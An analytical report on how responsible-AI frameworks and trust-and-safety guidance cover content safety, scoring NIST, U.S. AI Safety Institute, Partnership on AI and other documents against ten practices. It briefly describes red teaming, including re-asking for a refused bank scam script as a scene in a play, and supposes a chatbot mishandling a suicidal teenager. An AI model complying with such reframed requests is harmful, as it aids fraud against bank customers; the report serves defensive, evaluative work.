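# Content safety practices in responsible AI frameworks and guidance for technologists

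## Content safety, trust and safety, and responsible AI

Content safety is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harmful content and abuse that a product produces, carries or enables. Online platforms have done this work for decades, mostly on material that their users post. Makers of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, are now responsible for it too. Guidance on how they should do it comes from trust and safety, a profession that formed inside the platforms, and from responsible AI, a field of principles and standards for building and using AI systems well. These two bodies of guidance developed largely separately.

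Content safety cases vary widely. For example, a student might upload a photograph of a classmate to an image generator and ask for a nude version. The result would be non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning a real or generated sexual image of a person made or shared without their consent. If the classmate is under age, it would also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries, even for testing, unless the law makes an exception. Children already bully other children with generated sexual images, according to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection nonprofit Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies.

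A scam script is harder to recognise. A fraudster and a bank training its staff might both ask a chatbot what a caller from the bank's fraud department would say to a worried customer, and the wording alone doesn't show who is asking.

A chatbot can harm a suicidal teenager even when no abuser is involved. If the teenager writes about wanting to die, the chatbot can do harm by describing a method, by agreeing that things are hopeless, or by keeping up a long, friendly conversation without ever pointing to help. The trust and safety field already addresses suicide and self-harm, which is a core module in Stanford's *Free Trust and Safety Teaching Resources*.

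### How platforms built trust and safety

Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces a platform's rules on content and conduct and protects its users from abuse. In the 1990s, before the work had a name, the owners of websites and chat rooms deleted comments and blocked spammers themselves, usually without published rules or any way to appeal. Almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body.

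The auction site eBay was an early user of the term "trust and safety". TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that "trust" meant buyers' and sellers' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping them safe. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) gives a less flattering history, based on eBay's internal and public documents. The founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted a community that policed itself, while Meg Whitman, who led the company as it grew, wanted a centrally regulated marketplace. On Guarna's reading, trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting corporate control as protection of users, and other large platforms then adopted the model. The two accounts are compatible, because a marketplace that loses buyers to fraud has a commercial reason to protect them.

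Law also shaped content moderation. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) shielded platforms from liability for most of what users posted and let them moderate it. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) exempted hosts from liability if they removed illegal content quickly once they knew of it. Companies set up many of their trust-and-safety teams partly to comply with such rules, and the typical task became the takedown, which meant learning of a bad post, judging it and removing it. As social media increased the number of posts, companies added specialist teams, automated detection and public reports on what they removed.

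Much of the resulting knowledge stayed inside the companies. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, attribute this to threats against staff, doubts about how far competitors could lawfully coordinate, fear of revealing their methods to abusers, and concern for users' privacy. This began to change in February 2021, when nine companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Discord, launched the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership to write down common practices, as Axios reported in *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content* (2021). The partnership's framework became an international standard, ISO's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). It applies to any organisation that runs trust-and-safety operations for a public-facing digital product, a scope wide enough to include chatbots.

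Most trust-and-safety professionals are not content moderators, as Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, a study based on interviews with 47 people in the field. Outsiders tend to picture only the staff who look at terrible images. In the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, Stamos (2026) describes who does what. Policy staff write the rules, and operations staff apply them day to day and manage the reviewers. Engineers build classifiers and reporting tools. Data scientists measure how much abuse gets through, investigators trace networks of abusers, and a separate team responds to the police and handles emergencies.

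Abuse can be analysed in terms of actors, behaviours and content. François (2019) proposed this split for disinformation in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, and teachers of trust and safety now apply it to abuse in general. "Actors" covers who is responsible and what they intend, "behaviours" covers what they do and how, and "content" covers what the material contains. François observed that governments had focused on content, the most visible of the three, while companies had put more effort into behaviour. In March 2019, for example, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. The company said it did not remove them because of their posts, although some of the posts contained hate speech.

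Separating content, behaviour and actor shows what is wrong with treating the scam script as a content problem. The text looks harmless, but the behaviour might be thirty new accounts asking for the same script in eleven languages, and the actor might be a fraud ring that the company has banned before. A check on the text alone will miss both the pattern of requests and who is behind them.

### Where responsible-AI frameworks came from

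A responsible-AI framework is a document of principles, practices, standards or rules meant to guide how people design, develop, deploy and use AI. Governments, standards bodies, coalitions and companies issue them. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023) reviewed about 40 that offered practical steps as well as principles, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework to Microsoft's internal standard. A newer kind is the frontier safety framework, in which a company ties safeguards for its most capable models to severe risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

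Earlier responsible AI guidelines focused on concerns other than content safety. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group named seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. He noticed that the most frequent topics were those for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes, such as tools that measure bias in a model's decisions. Researchers working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning were already producing such tools, and *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) also describes the guidelines as reflecting that community's main concerns.

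The technology of the time probably mattered as much. The systems that worried people in the 2010s mostly scored, sorted and recommended, for example by rating loan applicants or matching faces. The people at risk were the ones the system judged, so the natural remedies were fair decisions and explanations of them. These concerns hardly covered users who set out to abuse the system. Only one of Hagendorff's 21 documents, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had abuse as its key issue.

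The early guidelines did address harm. Non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, appears in 60 of the 84 documents that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared. But the principle leaves open whether anyone must build a reporting form or assign people to read the reports.

### What changes when a model generates the content

Platform moderation mainly works by removing posts after other people have seen them and complained. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person in private, and there may be no post to remove once that person has read or copied it. Most useful intervention therefore has to happen earlier, during the model's training or between the request and the answer. Complaints also work differently, since a student who generates a harmful picture of a classmate will not report it, and the classmate may never have used the product.

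Responsibility for generated content is also harder to assign. Gahntz (2023) notes in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that a person writes a social media post, whereas an algorithm composes generated content from a person's prompt. Stamos calls generative AI a "creation surface" and adds that the actor in the three-part scheme may now be the AI system itself. That fits the case of the suicidal teenager well, since nobody in that conversation means harm and any dangerous sentence would come from the model. It fits the scam case less well, because the model there is closer to a tool.

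Some of the platforms' best tools work less well against newly generated material. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. It works well against pictures that circulate for years, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list until somebody finds it and adds it. To catch such material, companies need a safety classifier, also called a filter, which is a model that judges whether a prompt or an output breaks a content policy. Cruder filters have their own drawbacks. Gahntz reports that the image generator Midjourney for a time refused any prompt that contained words such as "cervix" to prevent sexualised pictures.

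The safety measures a company can take depend on its role. The developer trains or adapts a model, and the deployer puts it into a product that people use; one company can be both. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse hateful requests and can suspend accounts that break its terms, while Snapchat added its own precautions when it put a chatbot, My AI, into its app. The deployer is more likely to know that a user is fifteen, but it relies on the developer to change the model. Sites that host models for download can block access to them, a cruder measure that Hugging Face took in 2022 against GPT-4Chan, a language model trained on posts from a far-right message board. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer can neither monitor use nor cut it off, so it has to take most of its safety measures before release.

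### The ten practices and the scoring rule

Comparing documents written for such different purposes requires a fixed list of things to look for. This report uses its own list, given below.

1. *A written content policy* sets out what the product may not produce and what people may not use it for, in terms that staff can apply consistently. Developers usually put the binding part into an acceptable use policy, the terms on which others may use the model. Example: an image generator's policy bans sexual images of real people and tells reviewers how to treat a request for a swimsuit picture.

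2. *Training-data screening* means finding and removing illegal or dangerous material before a model learns from it. Removing known CSAM is not enough, because some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Example: a developer runs hash matching over a scraped image collection, reports the matches to the authorities, and keeps adult sexual images out of any set that also depicts children.

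3. *Adversarial testing for abuse*, or red teaming, is the deliberate attempt to make a system produce harmful output or serve abuse, so that its makers find the weakness first. The tester plays a determined abuser, which takes more than a list of rude questions. Example: after a refusal, the tester asks for the same scam script as a scene in a play.

4. *Input and output filtering* checks what users ask and what the model answers while the product is running. The check may be a safety classifier or a plain list of blocked terms, and it can stop an exchange, redirect it or flag it for review. Example: a classifier picks up the teenager's mention of suicide and the app shows a crisis line.

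5. *Labelling of generated content* lets people and other services tell that a model made something. Labels range from a visible notice to an invisible watermark or a record of the file's origin and edits. Example: a social network reads the watermark when someone uploads the picture and marks the post as AI-generated.

6. *Account-level detection and enforcement* looks for abuse across a user's whole activity, or across linked accounts, where filtering looks at single messages. The company can then warn, restrict or ban the people responsible. Example: investigators notice that one payment card funds all thirty accounts asking for bank scripts, and close them.

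7. *User reporting and appeal* gives people a way to tell the company about harm and to contest its decisions. For generative products the reporting channel has to be open to people without an account. Example: the classmate's parents report the picture through a public form, and a crime novelist appeals against a suspension.

8. *Referral and signal sharing* passes information to those who can act outside the company. Referrals go to the police or child-protection bodies, and signals about abusers and their methods go to other companies, within the law. Example: a developer alerts the police to a credible threat to someone's life and warns other AI companies about the fraud ring.

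9. *Transparency reporting* means publishing regular figures on abuse and on what the company did about it. Platforms count removed posts, but for a chatbot the useful unit is less obvious, and Gahntz suggests how often, and why, a system rejected users' prompts. Example: a half-yearly report gives the number of suspended accounts by type of abuse, with the share that the company restored on appeal.

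10. *Reviewer welfare* covers the people who must look at harmful material, including red teamers and those who label training data. Employers can limit exposure, rotate staff and pay for counselling. Example: a review tool blurs each image until the reviewer chooses to see it, although moderators of child abuse material have told researchers that such tools can hinder the work, as Shulruff and Menking note.

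Most of these practices come from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's *DTSP Best Practices*, which groups its examples under five commitments: product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. It covers written policies, advance detection, reporting, appeals, outside referral, sharing with industry, staff wellness and transparency reports. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview* has chapters on much the same subjects, and TSPA's *Common Automation Models* describes the blocklists behind the simplest filters. Data screening, stress-testing models and marking generated content come from Thorn, whose approach is safety by design, which means building protections into a product from its conception. Meta (2024) is among the companies that have committed to Thorn's principles.

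The scoring rule has three grades. A practice is "asked for" when a document names both an action and a party responsible for it, as in "Deployers should give users a way to report harmful output". It is "mentioned" when the subject comes up but the action or the party is missing, as in "feedback from affected people is valuable". Otherwise it is "absent". The rule requires a responsible party because Narayanan and Schoeberl found that many frameworks name no audience and others address one as broad as "AI practitioners", which makes it hard to assign the work to anybody.

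A "should" in voluntary guidance scores the same as a "must" in a statute, so the grade does not show whether a provision is legally binding or whether anyone complies with it. The list also favours the concerns of the field it came from. A framework written for hiring software will score badly on watermarks and reviewer welfare, though there may have been no reason to include either. A low score is more meaningful when the document is presented as covering generative AI or AI in general.

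## Studies that count what frameworks contain

Several research teams have counted what AI frameworks, laws and company policies contain, though none used the ten practices as its checklist. Content safety accounts for about 3% of the protective measures in one set of frameworks, but a quarter of the risks in a set of laws and company policies. The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, chose different documents and defined their categories differently.

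### The MIT scan of mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) counts actions, which makes it the study closest to the question here. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, collected 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that propose organised lists of ways to reduce AI risks. The documents include the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a California bill. The team extracted 831 mitigations from the 13 documents, defining a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk".

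The team had no ready-made scheme for sorting the mitigations, so they built one. They grouped the items from four documents, tried the grouping on a new document, and changed it where items didn't fit. They went through this process three times and ended with 23 subcategories, plus 16 items that fitted none of them, such as "avoiding hype". They had also hoped to use language models for much of the extraction. A first version of the paper, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (July 2025), reports that the models missed some mitigations, merged others and made a few up, so people went back through the documents and checked every entry. The December paper has the same totals as the July version.

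One of the 23 subcategories, "content safety controls", covers systems that detect, filter and label AI-generated content. It contains 22 mitigations (3% of the total) from six of the 13 documents. "User rights and recourse", which includes reporting channels and appeals, contains 19 (2%) from five documents. By comparison, testing and auditing has 127 mitigations and risk management has 125, about 15% each.

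The content safety subcategory is much narrower than the subject, so its 22 mitigations understate how much the frameworks deal with content safety. Saeri and colleagues put acceptable use policies under access management, for example, and automated misuse detection under post-deployment monitoring. Adding those two subcategories and user recourse to the 22 gives 22 + 23 + 50 + 19 = 114 mitigations, or about 14% of the 831.

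Even the wider definition omits several of the ten practices. The table below uses the scan's own examples to show where they ended up.

| Subcategory in the MIT scan | Mitigations | Documents (of 13) | Practice it includes | Other things it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety controls | 22 | 6 | Labelling, content filtering | Limits on creating deepfakes |
| Access management | 23 | 7 | Acceptable use policies | Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning |
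| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 | Detection of misuse | Tracking changes in a model's capabilities |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | 5 | User reporting and appeal | Requests for explanations |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 | Input and output filtering | Removing hazardous knowledge from a model |
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 | Red teaming | Penetration tests, compliance audits |
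| Data governance | 57 | 7 | Screening of harmful training data | Privacy controls |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 | Sharing of threat intelligence | Notices of security breaches |

The eight rows together contain 366 mitigations, or 44% of the total. That share is certainly too high, since it counts measures such as penetration tests of a company's servers, which have little to do with scam scripts or sexual images. The 14% figure also counts too much, though to a lesser degree, because it includes identity checks and capability tracking, and it leaves out red teaming and data screening. A better estimate would require checking each of the 831 entries against the ten practices.

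Two of the ten practices have no obvious place in the scheme. None of its 23 subcategories concerns reviewer welfare. The transparency subcategories cover model documentation, risk assessments, incidents and governance, but their examples don't include regular reports on abuse. The database may still contain an item on either practice under another heading.

The number of documents can be more informative than the number of mitigations, and the two can rank categories differently. Whistleblower protection has only 10 mitigations, but they come from seven documents, while the 22 mitigations for content safety controls come from six. The totals also don't show how evenly those six documents contributed. Each could contain three or four mitigations, or one could contain 17 and the other five one each.

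### How the choice of documents shapes the result

Two of the 13 documents, NIST's profile with 203 mitigations and the UK paper with 170, supply 45% of the 831 mitigations. The California bill supplies 10, so the NIST profile has about twenty times the bill's weight in the overall percentages, even though the profile is voluntary and the bill would bind companies if it became law. The imbalance arises because a document that splits its advice into many small steps produces a long list, while a statute can impose a heavy obligation in one sentence.

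The choice of documents matters at least as much. Saeri and colleagues started with documents they already knew, followed the references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. They did not draw a random sample or search systematically. They describe the result as a set of widely discussed documents aimed mostly at organisations that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose models. The set does not include Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* or the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's framework.

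The 3% is sensitive to which documents the team included. If the team had added one document from a child-protection group, with 40 mitigations that all belonged under content safety controls, the share would have risen from 22 of 831 mitigations (about 3%) to 62 of 871 (about 7%), with the other 13 documents unchanged. The scan is decent evidence about the documents that people in AI governance discuss most, but it doesn't show that guidance on content safety hardly exists, because much of that guidance was outside the set.

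### Naming a risk is different from asking for a practice

Content safety has a much larger share in counts of risks. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (June 2024), researchers from the company Virtue AI, Stanford and several other universities went line by line through eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers, and recorded every risk the documents named. This produced 314 distinct categories, which they arranged in four levels from general to specific. The study now serves mainly as a baseline.

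The researchers grouped violence and extremism, hate, sexual content, harm to children, and self-harm under "content safety risks". These make up 79 of the 314 specific categories (25%) and 17 of the 45 broader categories one level up (38%).

These percentages also depend on how the researchers divided the categories. They created 72 privacy categories by combining each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, and another 60 by combining each discriminatory act with each protected characteristic. Without those 132 combinations, content safety would make up 79 of the remaining 182 categories, or 43%.

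The researchers sorted the 16 company documents into 13 sets. All 13 prohibited harassment, and all except the Chinese company Baidu's explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse content. Only the policy of Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity. The researchers suggest that companies offering only language models had less reason to mention it.

The other 12 sets of policies did not permit the student to make a nude picture of a classmate, even though they did not mention such pictures explicitly. The request could still break a rule against harassment, sexual content or unlawful use, and such rules were common. A count of explicit mentions mostly measures how specific the wording is. Mistral, for instance, had no separate prohibitions on what the researchers call societal risks, such as fraud and political manipulation, and relied on a broad ban on illegal content.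 Specific wording is still useful, because the phrase "illegal content" gives little help to a reviewer deciding about a swimsuit picture.

A company's score can also depend on which of its documents a researcher reads. DeepSeek's terms for its online platform covered nearly all of the 17 broader content safety categories, while the licence for its open-weight model covered five in detail. Meta, by contrast, had a longer list of prohibitions for its Llama models than for its own AI service. Policies also change over time. OpenAI's 2023 usage policies named depictions of violence, but its 2024 policies did not.

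The AIR team's choice of documents probably made the industry look better than it is. The team left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because their policies were too general to add new categories. That is reasonable for building a full list of risks, but it means the coverage figures apply to companies that had already written detailed policies. A separate study of acceptable use policies covers 30 developers.

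EU law is the clearest example of documents naming risks without requiring anyone to act on them. The AIR team found 23 of its 45 broader categories across the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act. Part of that coverage came from recitals, the non-binding opening passages that explain an EU law's aims. The team found only seven categories when it counted just the risks to which the AI Act attached mandatory requirements. At the time, the Act had not entered into force, and nobody had drafted the codes of practice that would fill in some of its details.

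The team also found that no risk category from the content safety group appeared in the rules of all three jurisdictions. The categories that all three shared include automated decision-making, privacy violations and discrimination, which are the traditional concerns of responsible AI.

Company policies have a different limitation. An acceptable use policy that forbids fraud gives the company a written rule against the scam script, but it doesn't commit the company to filter requests, look for linked accounts or answer a victim's complaint. The AIR team likewise warns that a policy's wide coverage of risks does not indicate how much the company does about them.

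In the case study of China, the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the risk categories in the country's 2023 measures on generative AI. The exceptions were autonomous operation of systems and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, for which the companies relied on disclaimers that make users bear all the risks of using the service. Law can evidently influence the wording of a policy, but prohibitions and disclaimers both put the burden on the user.

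### Larger and later counts

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection, which by 2025 held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of the risks and appeared in 33% of the documents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 5% of the risks but appeared in 40% of the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still adds to the collection and published a *Repository Update* in December 2025.

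Calculating a content safety total from these figures requires some awkward choices. The repository puts child sexual abuse material under toxic content, along with profanity and inflammatory political speech. Humiliating sexual imagery is under fraud and manipulation, along with plagiarism by students. A case in which a chatbot fails a suicidal teenager might belong under toxic content, which includes harmful advice, or under "overreliance and unsafe use", which contains another 4% of the risks. A trust-and-safety team would probably handle all three, but a reader who looked only under "toxic content" would miss much of that work.

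The most recent count covers far more documents but relies much less on human readers. It uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) explains that MIT researchers expanded the project to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026. A language model rates how well each document covers each of the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the best-covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Toxic content and fraud are in neither group of five, so they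 rank somewhere in the middle.

That ranking deserves only modest confidence. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that, before a pilot on some 950 documents, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. They then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full set. The MIT group warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered simply because a document uses the language of governance. A fuller validation was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative published its *MIT AI Governance Map*, whose results come from a March 2026 snapshot. The archive also consists mostly of US government proposals, largely federal ones, so the ranking reflects what American lawmakers write about more than the rules in force around the world.

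The map is newer than the mitigation scan but doesn't update it, because the map rates coverage of risks. For example, a bill could cover scams at length without mentioning a reporting channel. The MIT researchers say they plan to follow the scan with a systematic review of mitigation frameworks, which would address some of the problems with the original 13 documents.

### Whether the trust-and-safety list is itself complete

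So far the comparison has looked for gaps in AI guidance using the trust-and-safety profession as the standard, but the profession's own lists may have gaps too. In *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested one of them, TSPA's scheme for classifying abusive content, against the community guidelines of 12 livestreaming platforms.

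The scheme matched the platforms' rules well overall, especially those of Twitch and YouTube. It only partly covered the rules of adult camming sites, where performers stream sexual content, and of AfreecaTV, a Korean livestreaming service. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that the profession's view of its own industry leaves out some kinds of platform.

This is roughly what one would expect of a profession that formed inside large American platforms. TSPA does teach that rules must account for local conditions, and the policy chapter described in its *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* ends with regional differences and regulation. But a standard list of abuses can still fit some products badly. A company that offers a chatbot for legal sexual role-play, or one that serves mostly Korean users, would be unwise to assume that such a list covers everything.

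Hallinan and colleagues examined types of abuse, so their result doesn't show whether the ten practices are complete. It still gives some reason for caution, since most of the ten come from the same professional tradition. AIR 2024 found similar regional differences among AI developers. Only the two Chinese companies in its sample, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules against disrupting social order.

### What counting leaves out

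Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a mitigation appears in the MIT scan need not reflect its importance or adoption. "Model alignment", for example, accounts for only 9 of the 831 mitigations, fewer than half as many as content safety controls. Yet the subcategory includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, and developers have used this method to train many of the best-known chatbots. The subcategory's 1% share therefore does not show that the method is marginal. Similarly, the 3% share for content safety may reflect neglect, or it may be low because a few instructions are enough to describe watermarking.

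A higher count does not always mean a better document. A vague sentence about filtering can add as much to the total as a full page of thresholds and responsibilities. The AIR team tried to account for this by giving half credit to risks that a policy mentioned without elaboration. The team also pointed out that some extra categories are undesirable. For example, rules against "subverting state power" raise Chinese companies' coverage scores, but the team regards the official pressure behind such rules as censorship.

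A more practical difficulty is that many mitigations aren't linked to a particular risk. Four of the 13 documents in the MIT scan linked none of their mitigations to particular risks, and some of the others left individual mitigations unlinked. The problem is worst for red teaming. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use the term for different activities done by different people. One company might hire biologists to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, while another asks former fraud investigators to try to get it to write a bank scam script. Both would count as red teaming, but only the second would help the bank's customers.

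Counting what frameworks contain also does not measure adoption. A framework can recommend an appeals process that no company ever sets up, and a company may run good filters without any framework having recommended them. Measuring adoption requires evidence about what companies do, and further evidence is needed to tell whether it reduces harm.

*AIR-BENCH 2024*, a later project by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, moved from studying documents to testing behaviour. It turned the 314 risk categories into 5,694 test prompts, about 18 per category, and used them to evaluate leading language models. Such a test can reveal whether a model answers requests its developer's policy forbids, or refuses requests the policy never mentions. It covers only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the classmate's parents would find a form for reporting the picture, or whether anyone at the company would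 read their report.

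## Voluntary guidance from public bodies and coalitions

Most guidance on responsible AI is voluntary. Public bodies and coalitions publish it, and companies decide how much of it to follow. The more detailed documents recommend most of the steps a company can take before abuse happens, such as writing policies, testing models and filtering requests. They are weaker on what to do afterwards. Of the four documents scored below, only one suggests restricting abusive users, and only one recommends a formal appeals process.

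### The general frameworks

The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are the shortest and most general of the documents. They call for systems that stay safe under foreseeable misuse, and for people harmed by a system to have the information they need to "challenge its output". These duties fall on "AI actors", which the OECD defines as everyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle. In the case of a fake nude picture of a classmate, the duties could fall on the company that trained the image generator, the developer of the app that embedded it, or both. The principles mention appeal but don't make any particular party responsible for providing it.

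NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and organised it around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains subcategories that describe desired outcomes, such as having practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. Version 1.0 does not prescribe filters or watermarks because NIST wrote it for all kinds of AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a revision, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

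ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Independent auditors can certify a company against it. An annex lists controls, including a way for outsiders to report a system's adverse impacts, but a company may omit a control if it justifies doing so. A certificate is therefore evidence of an orderly process, but little evidence that the company's content policy is good.

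In its Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023), the G7 asks organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems to red-team their models, share information about incidents and, "where technically feasible", use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can identify AI-generated content. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies publish accounts of how they apply the code.

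Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (May 2024) covers similar topics, including red teaming, incident reporting and content provenance, and also suggests input and output filters. It proposes dividing responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much control each has. Most of the other documents don't specify how to divide it.

### Four detailed documents

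NIST's companion to its framework deals much more directly with the daily work of content safety. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) shares its main title with the original and is better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks, one of which covers CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and lists suggested actions under the framework's subcategories. It is also the largest single source of mitigations in the MIT scan. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but it is still available for voluntary use.

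The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, from help with biological weapons to the generation of CSAM. The institute was part of NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guidance does not cover accidental harm, such as a chatbot responding badly to a suicidal teenager. It defines the relevant models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Some image generators are much smaller, and the institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse small models too.

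AI 800-1 appears never to have been finished. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and comments on the second closed on 15 March 2025. The tracker entry in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* lists its status since then as "processing consultation". A March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* still calls it a draft.

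The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academic institutions and civil society groups, publishes *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Developers select a model type and a release type on the website, which then lists "baseline" practices and more demanding "recommended" ones. The partnership calls the guidance a living document, but its examples of chatbots still include Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

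*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers and researchers who build models checklists, case studies and mitigation strategies for each stage of development. To produce it, the team, from the University of Colorado, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, spent 16 months reviewing more than 100 sources and consulting experts.

The table applies the three grades to these four documents and gives the wording that decided each grade. For the Partnership on AI, it uses the list for advanced models that companies offer through a controlled service, such as most commercial chatbots. For the playbook, it uses the stage on model use and monitoring.

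| Practice | NIST, AI 600-1 | U.S. AI Safety Institute, draft AI 800-1 | Partnership on AI | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written content policy | Asked for: "transparent acceptable use policies" | Asked for, from model hosts and app stores: "terms of service that reduce misuse risks" | Asked for: "clear terms of use prohibiting harmful applications" | Mentioned: "adherence to guidelines" |
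| Training-data screening | Asked for, for weapons information: "where appropriate, remove it" | Asked for: exclude "known CSAM/NCII images" | Absent | Belongs to another stage |
| Adversarial testing for abuse | Asked for: "Perform AI red-teaming" | Asked for: "Use red-teaming" | Asked for: "internal and external red teaming" | Asked for: "uncover model vulnerabilities" |
| Input and output filtering | Asked for: "Implement content filters" | Asked for: "limit unsafe queries and responses" | Asked for: "rate limiting and content filtering" | Asked for: "Block certain generated responses" |
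| Labelling of generated content | Asked for: "Use digital content transparency solutions" | Absent | Asked for: "Provide disclosure mechanisms" | Asked for: "explicit indication in the user interface" |
| Account-level detection and enforcement | Absent | Asked for: "place limitations on users" | Mentioned: "outlining enforcement policies" | Mentioned: "Misuse Indicators" |
| User reporting and appeal | Reporting asked for: "user feedback mechanisms". Appeal mentioned: "any mechanisms for recourse" | Reporting asked for: "channels and protections for reporting". Appeal absent | Reporting asked for: "clear feedback channels". Appeal absent | Both asked for: "flag problematic content" and "formal appeals processes" |
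| Referral and signal sharing | Asked for: "Report GAI incidents" | Asked for: "Share verified reports of misuse" | Asked for: "Notify appropriate regulators and partners" | Absent |
| Transparency reporting | Mentioned: "Compile statistics on actual policy violations" | Mentioned: "Regularly publish transparency reports" | Asked for: "aggregated usage insights and violation data" | Absent |
| Reviewer welfare | Asked for, as an assessment: "health and wellbeing impacts" | Absent | Asked for: "Enable workers to opt out of tasks" | Absent |

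All four documents recommend red teaming, filtering and some kind of reporting channel. The grades for AI 800-1 are generous, because data screening, filtering and limits on users all come from an appendix of example measures that organisations "can consider".

Some of the grades hide important gaps. NIST notes in the profile that researchers found hundreds of known CSAM images in common training datasets, but its action on removing material from training data covers only weapons information and intellectual property. In other actions, NIST asks organisations to assess training data for obscenity and violence, and to prevent their systems from generating CSAM. A company could follow all of these actions without hash matching its images, although a careful one would probably realise it should.

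Guidance on transparency reporting has a similar gap. NIST asks organisations to compile statistics on policy violations and takedown requests, but its actions on publishing reports concern system performance, feedback received and improvements made, so an organisation could keep its violation figures internal. The transparency reports in AI 800-1 cover evaluations, safeguards and risk management, but not the number of users restricted. The Partnership on AI asks for violation data as a recommended practice, while its baseline practice is to take part in developing a reporting standard.

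The documents also differ in how they treat people who look at harmful material. NIST asks organisations to assess the effects on workers exposed to sexual or violent content, but doesn't tell them what to do with the findings. The Partnership on AI makes more concrete recommendations, at least for people who label data or check a model's answers: pay above the local living wage, clear instructions, a way to report problems and the right to opt out of tasks. It does not mention counselling or limits on exposure.

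For the scam script, the main gap is account-level enforcement. Under the NIST profile, a company should red-team its model for "enhanced phishing content" and check how it handles requests for extortion or impersonation. The suggested actions don't include looking for thirty accounts making the same request or closing them. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute covers more of this case, recommending automated misuse detection with human checks, and cooperation with law enforcement and other companies to track incidents.

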